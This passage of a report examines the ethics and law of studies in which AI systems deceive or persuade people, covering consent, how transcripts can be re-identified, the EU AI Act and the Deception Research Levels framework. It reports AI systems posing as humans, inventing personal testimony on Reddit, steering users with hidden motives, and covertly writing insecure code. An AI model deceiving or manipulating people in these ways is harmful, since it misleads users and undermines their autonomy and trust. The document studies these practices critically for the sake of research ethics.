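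Researchers can combine open rules with ordinary consent. *Time to Talk* (2025) reports on 21 games of Mafia, averaging about eight players each, in which a few players secretly belong to a gang and the others try to identify them. The researchers told everyone that one player was an AI, which is close to the design that CICERO's team rejected. For *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), a review board approved a study of a similar game, and participants signed a consent form that disclosed the risks. Afterwards they signed a second form about deception, presumably because the researchers had concealed something beyond the bluffs in the game.

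The published accounts of the three public games mention no age check. Candussio and colleagues describe "players of different ages", and a science festival is likely to attract children. A ten-year-old can follow the rule that one chatbot may lie, but may not understand what it means for a university to keep and study a record of the game. "Human or Not?" required no registration, so its operators could not know who was playing. They instructed one bot to convince the other player that it was that player's future self and that the player was in great danger. This might well frighten a child, though an adult would probably laugh.

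Players cannot tell from a game's rules what its operators record. RogueAI saved its sessions but, according to the paper, no personally identifiable information. So Long Sucker's site promises "Data stays local. No tracking", yet the project's report analyses 8,231 messages that players typed.

It is not entirely clear which version of RogueAI the festival visitors played. According to the paper's main text, the extension that lets players design their own mystery was not active. But an appendix reproduces a player's request for a story about the eighteenth-century adventurer Count Cagliostro and dates it to the festival pilot. If the extension was active, some visitors may have questioned a liar whose instructions a model had written and no person had checked.

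### How many players an explanation at the end would reach

Operators who save their explanation for the end of a game reach only the people who finish it. Dividing the number of finished sessions by the number begun gives the share:

| | Sessions | Finished | Share reached | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RogueAI | 467 begun | 415 | 89% | 52 |
| So Long Sucker | 3,505 with at least one turn played | 605 | 17% | 2,900 |

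RogueAI reveals the liar immediately after the player's choice, so everyone who finished found out. The report on So Long Sucker describes no explanation at the end of the game. An explanation there could have reached 17 per cent of sessions, or 10.5 per cent if the 2,241 sessions in which somebody opened the game but never took a turn are included. These are percentages of sessions, not people, so somebody who walked away from one game may have finished another.

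Most players who quit had seen little of the game. Two-thirds of RogueAI's abandoned sessions ended after no more than one question. In the remaining 17 or so, the player had heard at least two answers but never learned who was lying. In So Long Sucker, 98 per cent of the players who quit did so before anyone had been knocked out. Only 1,117 sessions reached the twentieth turn, and even among these, an explanation at the end would have reached at most 54 per cent.

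The low figure does limited harm because players of So Long Sucker knew the most important fact from the start, which was that their opponents were AIs. Broken promises also usually become obvious on the board. If the site had passed off its AIs as people, up to 2,900 sessions would have ended with the player still deceived. Shorter rounds would help too. "Human or Not?" showed players a running tally of their correct guesses, so after each two-minute round they could find out whether they had been fooled.

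### Learning to spot lies, or to distrust everything

Candussio and colleagues consider the reveal central to RogueAI's value as a learning tool, because players can go back over the liar's answers knowing the truth. They did not test whether anyone improved. Players might learn to notice evasive answers, or they might simply become suspicious of every chatbot and doubt true answers as well as false ones.

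RogueAI doesn't reward blanket suspicion, because a player who distrusts both chatbots still has to choose between them and can do better than chance only by telling them apart. The game So Long Sucker does reward it, because every ally is a future enemy. In "Human or Not?", suspicion led players to misjudge real people, whom they took for bots in 27 per cent of games. Players recognised rude people as human 87 per cent of the time, but very polite people only 69 per cent. Bots can be rude too, and players identified vulgar bots only 52 per cent of the time. Some of the habits people bring to these games or pick up in them therefore make them easier to fool.

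There is direct evidence that a warning protects people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), chatbots argued with 3,208 Americans about politics. Some participants first read a short notice that AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48 per cent. Also telling participants which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect.

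Half is a rough figure. The notice reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people who had not read it moved by an average of 8.4 points. That reduction is closer to a quarter, probably because the two calculations weight the topics differently. The result is still more encouraging than those of the experiments with slanted writing assistants, in which warnings had no effect. A chatbot that argues openly may be easier to resist than one that finishes people's sentences.

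The notice did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which suggests that people did not become suspicious of everything. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so Orchinik and Rand could not test whether the warned participants would also have resisted an honest chatbot, and they leave that question to later research.

Games that teach people about fake news have faced the same doubt. A reanalysis of five studies found that two of these games, Bad News and Go Viral!, mostly led players to call more stories false, whether or not they were. Later evidence is more favourable. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making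 them more inclined to reject both. Other experiments found that these games work better with feedback exercises, mainly because players then become better at recognising real news. This supports RogueAI's practice of showing players the truth straight away, although judging a headline differs from questioning a chatbot.

The closest evidence on AI comes from Fan and colleagues, whose study of con artists and charity appeals tested a teaching game. Players took the role of a language model in training, choosing the next word or the better of two answers, and saw how such a model learns to persuade. Afterwards, their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI were 42 per cent lower than those of people who had watched the video on the history of AI. If half of the video group had given in, about 37 per cent of the players would have. The study had 274 participants, and the result was only just statistically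 significant.

Fan and colleagues see signs that players became more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game offered more to the charity, Save the Children, than the video group did (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the con artist ($43 compared with $61). But these groups were small, and players were less likely to give anything to the charity as well as to the con artist. This suggests the game made them more cautious but perhaps didn't improve their judgement much. RogueAI's operators could test for both effects by asking players to return a week later and take advice from several chatbots, some honest and some not, then counting how often they rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice.

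## Publishing the conversations of people who were misled

Games and experiments with AI opponents produce records of what people typed. Other researchers could use these records to check results or build software that detects deception. But the people in them did not always know that anyone was keeping their messages, and the records may show them being fooled.

### What a transcript exposes

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot with a hidden motive whether she should change careers. She mentions that she runs a ward in a small coastal hospital, has fallen out with her deputy and has lived alone since the spring. She never gives her name, but anyone who works there would recognise her in a published transcript and see that she accepted bad advice from a machine. Such records could also help fraudsters find likely victims. If names were attached, transcripts from Fan's experiment with the con artist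 would identify the people who agreed to pay.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes what could happen to these people if someone identified them. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted to weak technical skills, and others described uses of AI that may have broken their employers' rules. Nobody had set out to mislead these professionals. People who lost an argument to a lying chatbot would face embarrassment as well as these risks if they were identified.

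It is unclear how often people confide in an AI opponent, because the published accounts of CICERO, the Zurich experiment and So Long Sucker give no figures. In several of the interviews, people gave a fairly vague first answer, then revealed details that made a research project recognisable when the AI asked follow-up questions. An opponent that asks questions to find the best argument could easily have the same effect.

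Transcripts can also help someone train a more persuasive model, especially if they come with ratings of what each person believed before and after. This kind of training does not always work: the Zurich model trained on successful forum comments earned fewer deltas than the team's generic model. But before-and-after ratings are much better training data than deltas.

### What other researchers could learn

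Open data would settle some of the doubts about these studies. Anyone with the AIs' messages and moves from So Long Sucker, for instance, could check how often "as promised" came before a broken promise.

Building lie detectors also requires examples. Brown and colleagues mention one that other researchers built from about 17,000 annotated Diplomacy messages. The senders had marked which of their own messages were truthful, so they knew what they were contributing.

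Much of this work needs only the AI's half of the conversation. For example, the classifier that identified the liar in RogueAI used only the chatbots' replies. Publishing only that half would protect people considerably but not completely, because chatbots often repeat what people tell them.

### How three teams handled the record

CICERO's team was the most careful. WebDiplomacy's software removed personal details from the almost 13 million training messages before Meta received them. The team tested the software on 100 games that people had redacted by hand, and it removed everything they had removed. This result is good but not conclusive, because software that missed details in up to 3 per cent of all games, or about 1,200 of the 40,408, could still get a perfect score on 100 games chosen at random. Only the paper's authors could use the messages, and they promised never to release them.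 They also knew that outsiders can sometimes extract training text from a finished model.

The researchers asked players for permission to publish their exchanges with CICERO only after telling them that it was an AI. This order is right because someone who agrees at the start of a study cannot know that the transcript will show her being misled. But people who felt foolish may have refused, so the published exchanges may make both the players and the AI look better than they were.

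The Zurich team did not ask users for their consent. After the experiment became public, Reddit authorised the forum's moderators to release the AI's comments. The released comments are not labelled by experimental arm or model, so nobody can use them to check the team's percentages.

The So Long Sucker project told players that their data would stay local and that nobody would be tracked. This appears to be untrue, because the project's page quotes three of the players' messages word for word and compares win rates by "traffic sources", so somebody recorded where visitors came from. The page doesn't mention asking players for consent or telling them that anyone would study their messages.

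The promise was already in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* before the study of human players, when the article covered only games between AIs. Another early version invited readers to play with their own API keys, which are passwords for a paid AI service, and to download the data. The promise may have been true for games run that way, and the developer probably forgot to change it. The project's public code repository contains full logs of games between AIs, but nothing in the report suggests that any human messages are public beyond the three quotations, which are harmless attempts to trick the AIs into obeying.

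So the harm was probably slight, but a player who read the promise had good reason to think that nobody would see what she typed.

### What the Zurich comments contain

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 released comments. It labelled 74.8 per cent as citing outside sources, such as laws or studies, and 93.3 per cent as disagreeing with or correcting the poster. People go to r/ChangeMyView for disagreement, but earlier studies of human comments there found roughly equal amounts of agreement and disagreement. Those studies covered other threads, so the comparison is loose.

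The AI appealed to personal experience in 64.7 per cent of its comments. A program has no personal experience, so if the labels are right, those comments contained false testimony. Only 3.9 per cent included formal credentials. The models seem to have relied on claims of lived experience rather than qualifications, and such claims are harder for a reader to check.

Other figures are less reliable. Jaidka and Ahmed report that 67.2 per cent of the comments either claimed an identity or targeted the poster's. Their examples show that general mentions of teenagers or American tourists counted as targeting, so the share that addressed the poster's own identity must be lower. They also list confirmation bias among the most common mental shortcuts the comments exploited, but by their own count it appeared in 24.4 per cent of comments, behind four others.

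### Whether to use data that people never agreed to give

Jaidka and Ahmed defend their use of the comments by arguing that persuasive AI is already in circulation, that ignoring the episode would not reduce the danger, and that rules should be based on what such systems did rather than on speculation. They did not approach anyone or repeat any of the deception.

The main argument against using the data is that it would encourage other teams to run similar experiments, which the moderators also argued against publishing the original study. Every later study that draws on the comments makes the experiment look a little more worthwhile. The posters also never agreed to take part, which remains a problem even if a second team has good intentions.

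Some critics doubt that the experiment measured persuasion properly. Willison objects that the AI invented stories, and *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025) argues that many of the forum's other posters were probably bots. These are good reasons to distrust the delta rates, but they matter much less to a study of what the AI wrote, because the text is the same whoever read it.

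On balance, the analysis was justified. It uses text the AI wrote, was done by a different team, and lets the forum's members learn what the accounts did to them. The original researchers are anonymous, so they gain little credit from it. These reasons would not justify publishing the posters' replies, or the profiles the original team built from their posting histories, because those belong to people whom the researchers could still ask for consent.

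Jaidka and Ahmed's reason for skipping ethics review is weaker. They say the posts are public, non-human and free of personally identifiable information. But the AI wrote every comment in reply to a particular person, and in one published example the words marked as targeting the poster include "you a centrist". Anyone who traces that comment to its thread could find the username of the person whose politics the AI was guessing. A short review might have led Jaidka and Ahmed to paraphrase their examples.

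### Why removing names is not enough

Most teams that publish conversations use software to mask details such as names, places and dates. The software leaves ordinary descriptions, which an AI with web search can now combine to identify the speaker. Scientists mentioned a publication in 24 interviews from Anthropic's set, and Li had an AI agent look for each publication. The agent found the right one for six of the interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author and so reveal the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

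Li urged Anthropic to take the data down, debrief the participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". People told this would be unlikely to expect that a stranger could identify them.

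With real interviews, nobody can be sure how many identifications are right. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, solved this by generating 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people whose names they knew. The best models named the right person in about 48 per cent of them. Wen and Li then took 143 interviews in which at least one model had named the right person, altered them in several ways and had twelve model set-ups try to identify the people again.

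| What the researchers did to the text | Characters changed | Average success | Best attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masked names and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked them and paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removed passages that a trained model judged risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replaced true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

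False details worked less well than hoped because some models identified the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. They also make the data less accurate, which is a drawback in research on deception.

These people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they were unusually easy to find. Among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. Most players of a board game would be even harder to trace. But the models are improving, and nobody can take back a published file. Wrong answers also do harm, because a stranger could get a reputation for having fallen for a conspiracy theory. When the right name was in a model's search results but the model didn't choose it, it named a wrong person 81.6 per cent of the time.

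Rewriting transcripts can protect people better than ordinary masking does. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started from 53 of the real interviews that an AI agent had linked to a person or a small group. Its system first uses web search to work out which details could identify someone. It then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and drafts several replacements for the risky passages. It picks the version that leaks least, and if versions tie, the one that loses the least information. Depending on the model, attackers identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 people after ordinary masking, and between none and seven after rewriting.

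The rewritten interviews kept 72 to 76 per cent of the information the researchers tested for. That may be enough for a study of people's attitudes, but a study of persuasion often depends on exact wording. The system can run on researchers' own computers, so they can protect private conversations without sending them to another company.

### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person. Data are anonymous, and so exempt, only if nobody is reasonably likely to have the means to identify the person, given the cost and time involved. When identification takes four minutes and costs 50 cents, many transcripts without names probably fail that test. The law also applies to organisations outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

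Anyone who collects such data needs a legal basis, which may be consent or, for a public university, a task in the public interest. They must collect no more than they need and tell people what the data is for. The law generally allows them to reuse existing data for research if they add safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. It is stricter about data on political opinions, religion, health, ethnicity and sexuality, which they can use only with explicit consent or under another specific exception. A transcript of a debate about immigration will almost certainly contain a political opinion. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the stricter rules also cover inferred traits, so they would apply to guesses like those in the Zurich profiles.

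A person who consented to the use of her data can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Analyses already done remain lawful. She can usually have her data erased, unless this would make the research impossible or seriously damage it. If the university's legal basis was the public interest rather than consent, she can object, but the university may refuse if it needs the data for its public-interest task.

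Publication has no general exemption from these data protection rules, although countries may make exceptions for academic expression. If a participant asks for published data to be erased and is entitled to this, the researchers must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data about the request. They can't do much about copies on strangers' computers, so a promise that participants may withdraw later means little once the conversations are freely available.

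*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026) recommends that consent forms explain how researchers will collect, store and use the data. It also asks researchers to consider beforehand whether people may tell the chatbot something sensitive. In many studies a commercial company runs the model, so the form should also name that company.

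### Releasing the record in stages

Researchers can avoid choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing by giving different people different amounts.

| What they release | Who receives it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and individual ratings, without text | Anyone | Checking averages and finding out how many people stayed misled |
| Redacted and rewritten text | Researchers who register and agree not to identify anyone | Studying tactics and training detectors |
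| Full text | Vetted researchers, on the host's own computers | Studying exact wording and checking the redaction |

An outsider can use the open level to count how many people left the conspiracy study more convinced than they arrived. This requires only each person's three ratings and which way the chatbot argued. The researchers should leave out ages and places, which could identify someone in a small group.

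Outsiders may be able to test software on the transcripts without seeing the full text. Wen and Li have kept their synthetic interviews private because the interviews describe real people, and are designing a service that would let others use them for research under controlled access. A team that holds deception transcripts could do something similar by running other teams' detectors on its own computers and returning only the scores. If a participant withdrew, that team would have only one copy to delete.

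This arrangement costs money, and someone has to decide who counts as a vetted researcher. A university can ask its ethics committee, but a hobbyist with a popular game has no equivalent. Vetting also tends to favour well-known institutions, and a host might turn away critics who want to check its results. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each refusal would make it harder to exclude critics. A hobbyist who cannot manage any of this can publish the statistics and delete the conversations.

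## What the law requires and what frameworks have been proposed

Data protection law governs what happens to a conversation after someone has typed it, while the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems offered or used in the EU, governs the AI system itself. The provisions that matter most to anyone who sets the public against an AI opponent are the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and its requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

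### A ban that depends on harm

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maker need not have intended any of this, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives. A companion provision bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways.

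Few of the experiments so far would meet the harm condition. A festival visitor who shuts off the wrong chatbot has lost nothing, and nobody took money from the people who agreed to pay Fan's con artist. The chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories is harder to classify, because it changed beliefs and the ban concerns decisions. If someone left the conversation convinced that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft, a regulator would still have to show what she was likely to do next.

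The adviser in *The Hidden Puppet Master* would be more likely to break the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation if a company released it as a product, since some versions steered people towards risky investments while appearing to help them. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### How far the Act exempts research

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development on any system before its release. According to Starace and colleagues, the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that a system built only to study deceptive stimuli falls outside the Act.

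A chatbot that a university team instructs to argue for conspiracy theories, uses in one experiment and then switches off fits the scientific exemption fairly well. Sending volunteers to an ordinary commercial chatbot does not make that chatbot exempt. A company whose persuasion game supplies data for a paper but also attracts customers probably cannot claim the exemption either, because the game has two purposes.

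The exemption for work before release does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 set strict rules for such tests, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An authority must approve the plan, and the test may normally last no more than six months. Participants must agree freely after learning the test's nature, objectives and duration, and that they can refuse or leave. Those who leave need not give a reason and can have their personal data deleted.

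The Act defines this consent as agreement by someone who has been told everything relevant to their decision to take part, which leaves hardly any room for authorised deception.

Few AI opponents are high-risk under the Act. The most likely exception is a system meant to influence how people vote, which the Act explicitly lists. A chatbot that bluffs in a board game is not listed, so its operators need not follow these consent rules. A public trial must still respect the ban on manipulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows real-world tests only "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5".

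These limits probably would not stop a repeat of the Zurich experiment. The exclusion of real-world testing is part of the exemption for work before release, and the Act describes such testing as a way to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The Zurich team built its system solely for science and was not checking whether it met those requirements. On that reading, a European university could run the same covert experiment today outside the Act, while a small company with an honest debate game would have to comply with it. Under the Act's preamble, exempt research should still follow recognised ethical standards. In practice, this leaves oversight to ethics committees, and the Zurich committee could only give advice.

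### The duty to reveal an AI

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Users must be told no later than the first interaction. The duty applies to finished systems rather than the models inside them, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Somebody who builds a game on another company's model therefore cannot leave disclosure to that company.

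In Chambers' *Same NPC, Different Rules*, a lawyer argues that the disclosure duty covers game characters that hold real-time conversations with players. Whether operators need a notice depends on how obvious the AI is. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, AI characters in video games may be obvious enough to need no notice, while AI avatars in immersive environments may not be. The audience also matters, particularly if it may include children. Festival visitors who sit down to question two chatbots know they are talking to AI. Meta would need the research exemption to repeat its CICERO test in Europe, because CICERO's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI.

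A guessing game such as "Human or Not?" does not satisfy a literal reading of the law, because it tells players only that their partner may be a bot and doesn't reveal the truth until two minutes later. Schoenegger's quiz, which gave a similar warning, would have the same problem if a company ran it for profit. Applying the law this way would make little sense for players who came to the site for that uncertainty, and a regulator might well accept the warning as sufficient. An operator who wants to be sure should ask a regulator first.

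### What applies in December 2026

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The regulation moved several dates but did not postpone the manipulation ban or the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay for labelling AI-generated content does not extend to systems that interact with people.

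| Provision | Date of application | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Delay for older systems |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
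| Most duties for high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Postponed |

The manipulation ban was therefore in force only for the last weeks of the Zurich experiment, and the disclosure duty not at all.

The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines on Article 50 in July. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. By November, its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and provided the translations, so they presumably apply now. The guidelines advise regulators and companies but do not bind the courts.

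### Bot laws in American states

American states have passed narrower laws. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the conversation in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law would not have covered CICERO and would have covered few if any of the Zurich comments.

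A debate on rent control could be different, because Californians sometimes vote on it directly. The law is meant to cover a campaign that sends undisclosed chatbots to a debate site before such a vote. A researcher who only wants to measure persuasion has a different purpose, but relying on that defence a week before the election would be unwise.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, an exemption that would probably cover an AI Diplomacy player. A bot that debates each visitor once would probably not count as a companion. A 2025 Maine law is broader. It requires businesses to disclose chatbots that could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a person, so it might apply to a site that charges for its debates.

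None of these laws requires an operator to reveal that a chatbot has a hidden goal. A company could label its adviser as an AI without disclosing whose interests the chatbot serves, as long as the company followed other rules, such as those on misleading advertising.

### What AI researchers reported

The law leaves most academic experiments to professional standards, so it matters whether AI researchers follow them. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read all 9,556 papers from five recent meetings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, and found that 838 (8.8 per cent) involved collecting new data from people.

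| Share of those papers that reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethical review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Participants' consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

The combined figures imply that roughly 530 of the papers came from AAAI, so only about 14 of those reported consent. Actual practice was probably better, because researchers may obtain consent without mentioning it. Many papers may also have involved only people who labelled images or rated answers, and researchers in the field disagree on whether such workers are research participants. McKee removed a few false positives after spot checks but calls the count exploratory.

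The gap between the conferences is more informative than the averages. NeurIPS had introduced a checklist in 2021 that asks authors about ethics review and participants' pay. The checklist may not explain the whole gap, because the conferences attract different kinds of work, but other conferences could easily copy it.

These figures are out of date because they predate nearly all the experiments with persuasive language models. Practice in those experiments looks better. The four paid persuasion studies by Schoenegger's and Hackenburg's teams and their successors all reported ethics review. Public games still resemble the older pattern, and the papers on RogueAI and "Human or Not?" mention neither consent nor review. However, these half a dozen studies are too few to replace a new count.

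McKee also describes a problem specific to companies, some of which ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements before they talk with an unreleased model. Even if the agreement lets people report harm, a participant who cannot follow the legal language may stay silent for fear of being sued or losing her pay. Companies can set up their own independent review, as Microsoft did in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019, but reviewers need to hear from participants to know when something has gone wrong.

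### Levels of danger for deception research

Starace and colleagues propose Deception Research Levels for research on deceptive AI. The system is modeled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes, which depend on what the microbe can do rather than why somebody is studying it. An evaluator scores each AI project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, and the highest score sets its level. Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it.

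| Level | Safeguards it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics approval, consent where applicable, a record of how the deception works, and a reveal | A program that bluffs at liar's poker |
| 2 | Restricted access to the code, less technical detail in publications, and a discussion of possible misuse | CICERO |
| 3 | Methods to detect and counter the deception, a named person in charge, monitoring with an automatic stop, and outside review before publication | A model trained to write insecure code without telling the user |
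| 4 | Vetted staff, notice to a government body, an independent security audit, and restricted publication | A system that hides benefits to companies in amendments to real US bills |

Using the highest score rather than an average changes the result for the third example, the model that wrote insecure code. It scored 3 for the number of ethical principles it could violate, but only 1 or 2 on everything else. An average would have put it alongside CICERO, although its only function was to cause harm that users would not notice.

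The requirement to develop a defence is the most useful part of level 3. Researchers who study deception often build a more deceptive system, then recommend that somebody else build a detector. This rule would require them to work on a defence themselves. Starace and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to meet the requirement in some cases, because standard safety training has failed to remove deception that researchers deliberately trained into models.

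CICERO scored 2 on every dimension. Starace and colleagues reason that losing a game is a recoverable harm and that a system so closely tied to Diplomacy would need substantial rebuilding before anyone could misuse it elsewhere. They concede that the framework would not have flagged CICERO in advance, because Meta's team was trying to build an honest negotiator. This overlooks the team's plan from the start to let people believe they were playing only against humans, which a form with a question about participants' false beliefs would have caught.

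The rating also shows that a level is weak evidence of whether a team met that level's requirements. Level 2 requires a reveal in addition to the ethics approval required at level 1. CICERO's published discussion of ethics does not mention ethics approval, and the reveal came weeks late for some players.

### A score for the Zurich experiment

Starace and colleagues did not rate the Zurich experiment. The Zurich scores below are an unofficial application of their published criteria, and another evaluator could reasonably score some criteria differently.

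| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 4 means | CICERO | Zurich (unofficial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles at risk | None, or barely any | All five | 2 | 3 |
| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Critical or cascading harm | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction is possible | The harm is permanent | 2 | 3 |
| Scale | Individuals | Society, or several platforms | 2 | 3 |
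| Vulnerability | No targeting of anyone | Targeted exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 | 3 |

The five principles are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it. The experiment compromised at least three of them. Posters could not choose whether to take part, the team guessed at their private traits, and nobody could tell who was behind the accounts. But the experiment had a possible public benefit, so a 4 would be too harsh.

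Severity and vulnerability both score 3, mainly because of the invented survivor of sexual abuse, since a real survivor who felt betrayed might not recover quickly. A 4 would require the team to have sought out survivors, which it did not do. Correction was difficult because more than half of the posts had disappeared, and the harm reached a whole forum.

All five scores therefore put the experiment at level 3, but there is a good argument for level 4. Elsewhere in their proposal, Starace and colleagues write that research crosses into level 4 when its mechanism is "designed or optimized to evade detection". The Zurich accounts waited a random interval before posting, and the team trained one model to match the forum's style. An evaluator could also raise the score for scale to 4, since the method would work on almost any forum. That alone would move the project to level 4, because the highest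 score sets the overall level.

Level 3 would have required the Zurich team to develop a way to detect its own comments, which the forum's moderators could have used. Level 4 would have added a security audit and a notice to the government. But neither level requires more consent than level 1, which requires it only where applicable. A team could therefore vet its staff, secure its code and hire auditors without telling the posters anything.

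This follows from the framework's purpose, which is mainly to rate how much damage other people could do with a deceptive mechanism. That is a sensible concern for a published method, but it is separate from what participants go through. A model that plays the party game Werewolf got the same five scores as CICERO, largely because its skill at lying in ordinary language could help scammers. Whether human players knew they were facing an AI did not affect the scores.

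The framework also leaves out persuasion, so it covers Claude's attempts to defend wrong quiz answers but not its equally one-sided defence of right ones. It seems to exclude the Hong Kong chatbot's arguments about an unfair manager, because nobody can show that a moral rating of 7 is false, although it might still cover the chatbot for pretending to be neutral. The framework also excludes a model's accidental errors, which would rule out most of the inaccurate claims in Hackenburg's experiments, even though those claims may have left people just as misinformed.

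The framework has had little testing. Starace and colleagues rated all eight of their example projects themselves, and they ask outsiders to check whether different evaluators would assign the same levels. Until someone does, the scores should be treated as only a starting point for a committee's discussion.

### Experiments as controlled infections

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, also borrow from medicine, but they start with the participants. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues use "social challenge study" to mean research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception or loss of privacy. Their examples include the Zurich experiment and a study in which University of Minnesota researchers sent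 flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, to see whether the flaws would get through.

Doctors may run a challenge trial only if no other method would answer the question. Sen and colleagues observe that online researchers nearly always have some alternative, such as a simulation or an archive of old discussions. They would therefore have researchers document why the alternative could not provide equally valid and realistic knowledge. A written record would improve on the Zurich team's explanation after the fact. But covert researchers could easily use the word "realistic" as an excuse, because a study is always less realistic when people know about it, so a committee should also ask how much the extra realism is worth.

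Doctors must also protect people outside the trial, for example by isolating volunteers while they are infectious. Participants can spread false beliefs too, such as when they repeat an invented statistic to a sister. The woman who called on everyone to stand up to people in power after talking to the conspiracy chatbot might have posted that appeal online if the researchers had not corrected the chatbot's claims first. The debriefings described so far include no question about whether participants have already passed a claim on, although researchers could easily add one to any study that lasts more than one session.

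Fair selection is harder to transfer, because nobody has defined what a "healthy" participant is in an experiment on persuasion. Sen and colleagues suggest screening out people with known risk factors for believing misinformation, such as insecure work, but warn that vulnerability depends on the situation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* could easily have applied this advice by keeping participants known to have asked for help with loneliness away from the chatbot that encouraged dependence. The drawback of such screening is that researchers learn least about the people whom a manipulative product would hurt most.

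Public engagement means consulting the people a study may affect before the study starts, and consulting them more when the work is riskier. Consultation is useful only if researchers accept a refusal. If researchers cannot ask each person for consent, Sen and colleagues want them to get approval from the platform or its moderators.

### What a dose of persuasion would be

In a challenge trial, doctors use the smallest dose of the pathogen that will produce a usable result. Sen and colleagues want social researchers to limit exposure in the same way, by controlling how often, how intensely and for how long people encounter harmful content. They describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which just answering 18 survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 per cent. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered a choice between the conspiracy theory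 and an ordinary explanation.

For a persuasive model, the dose could mean the number of messages, the share of false claims, the use of personal information, or the time before the correction. Past results suggest that investigators can reduce some of these without making the model less persuasive. Fabrication added nothing to persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments, so the lowest effective dose of deliberate lies about ordinary politics may well be zero, although lies seem to matter more for conspiracy theories.

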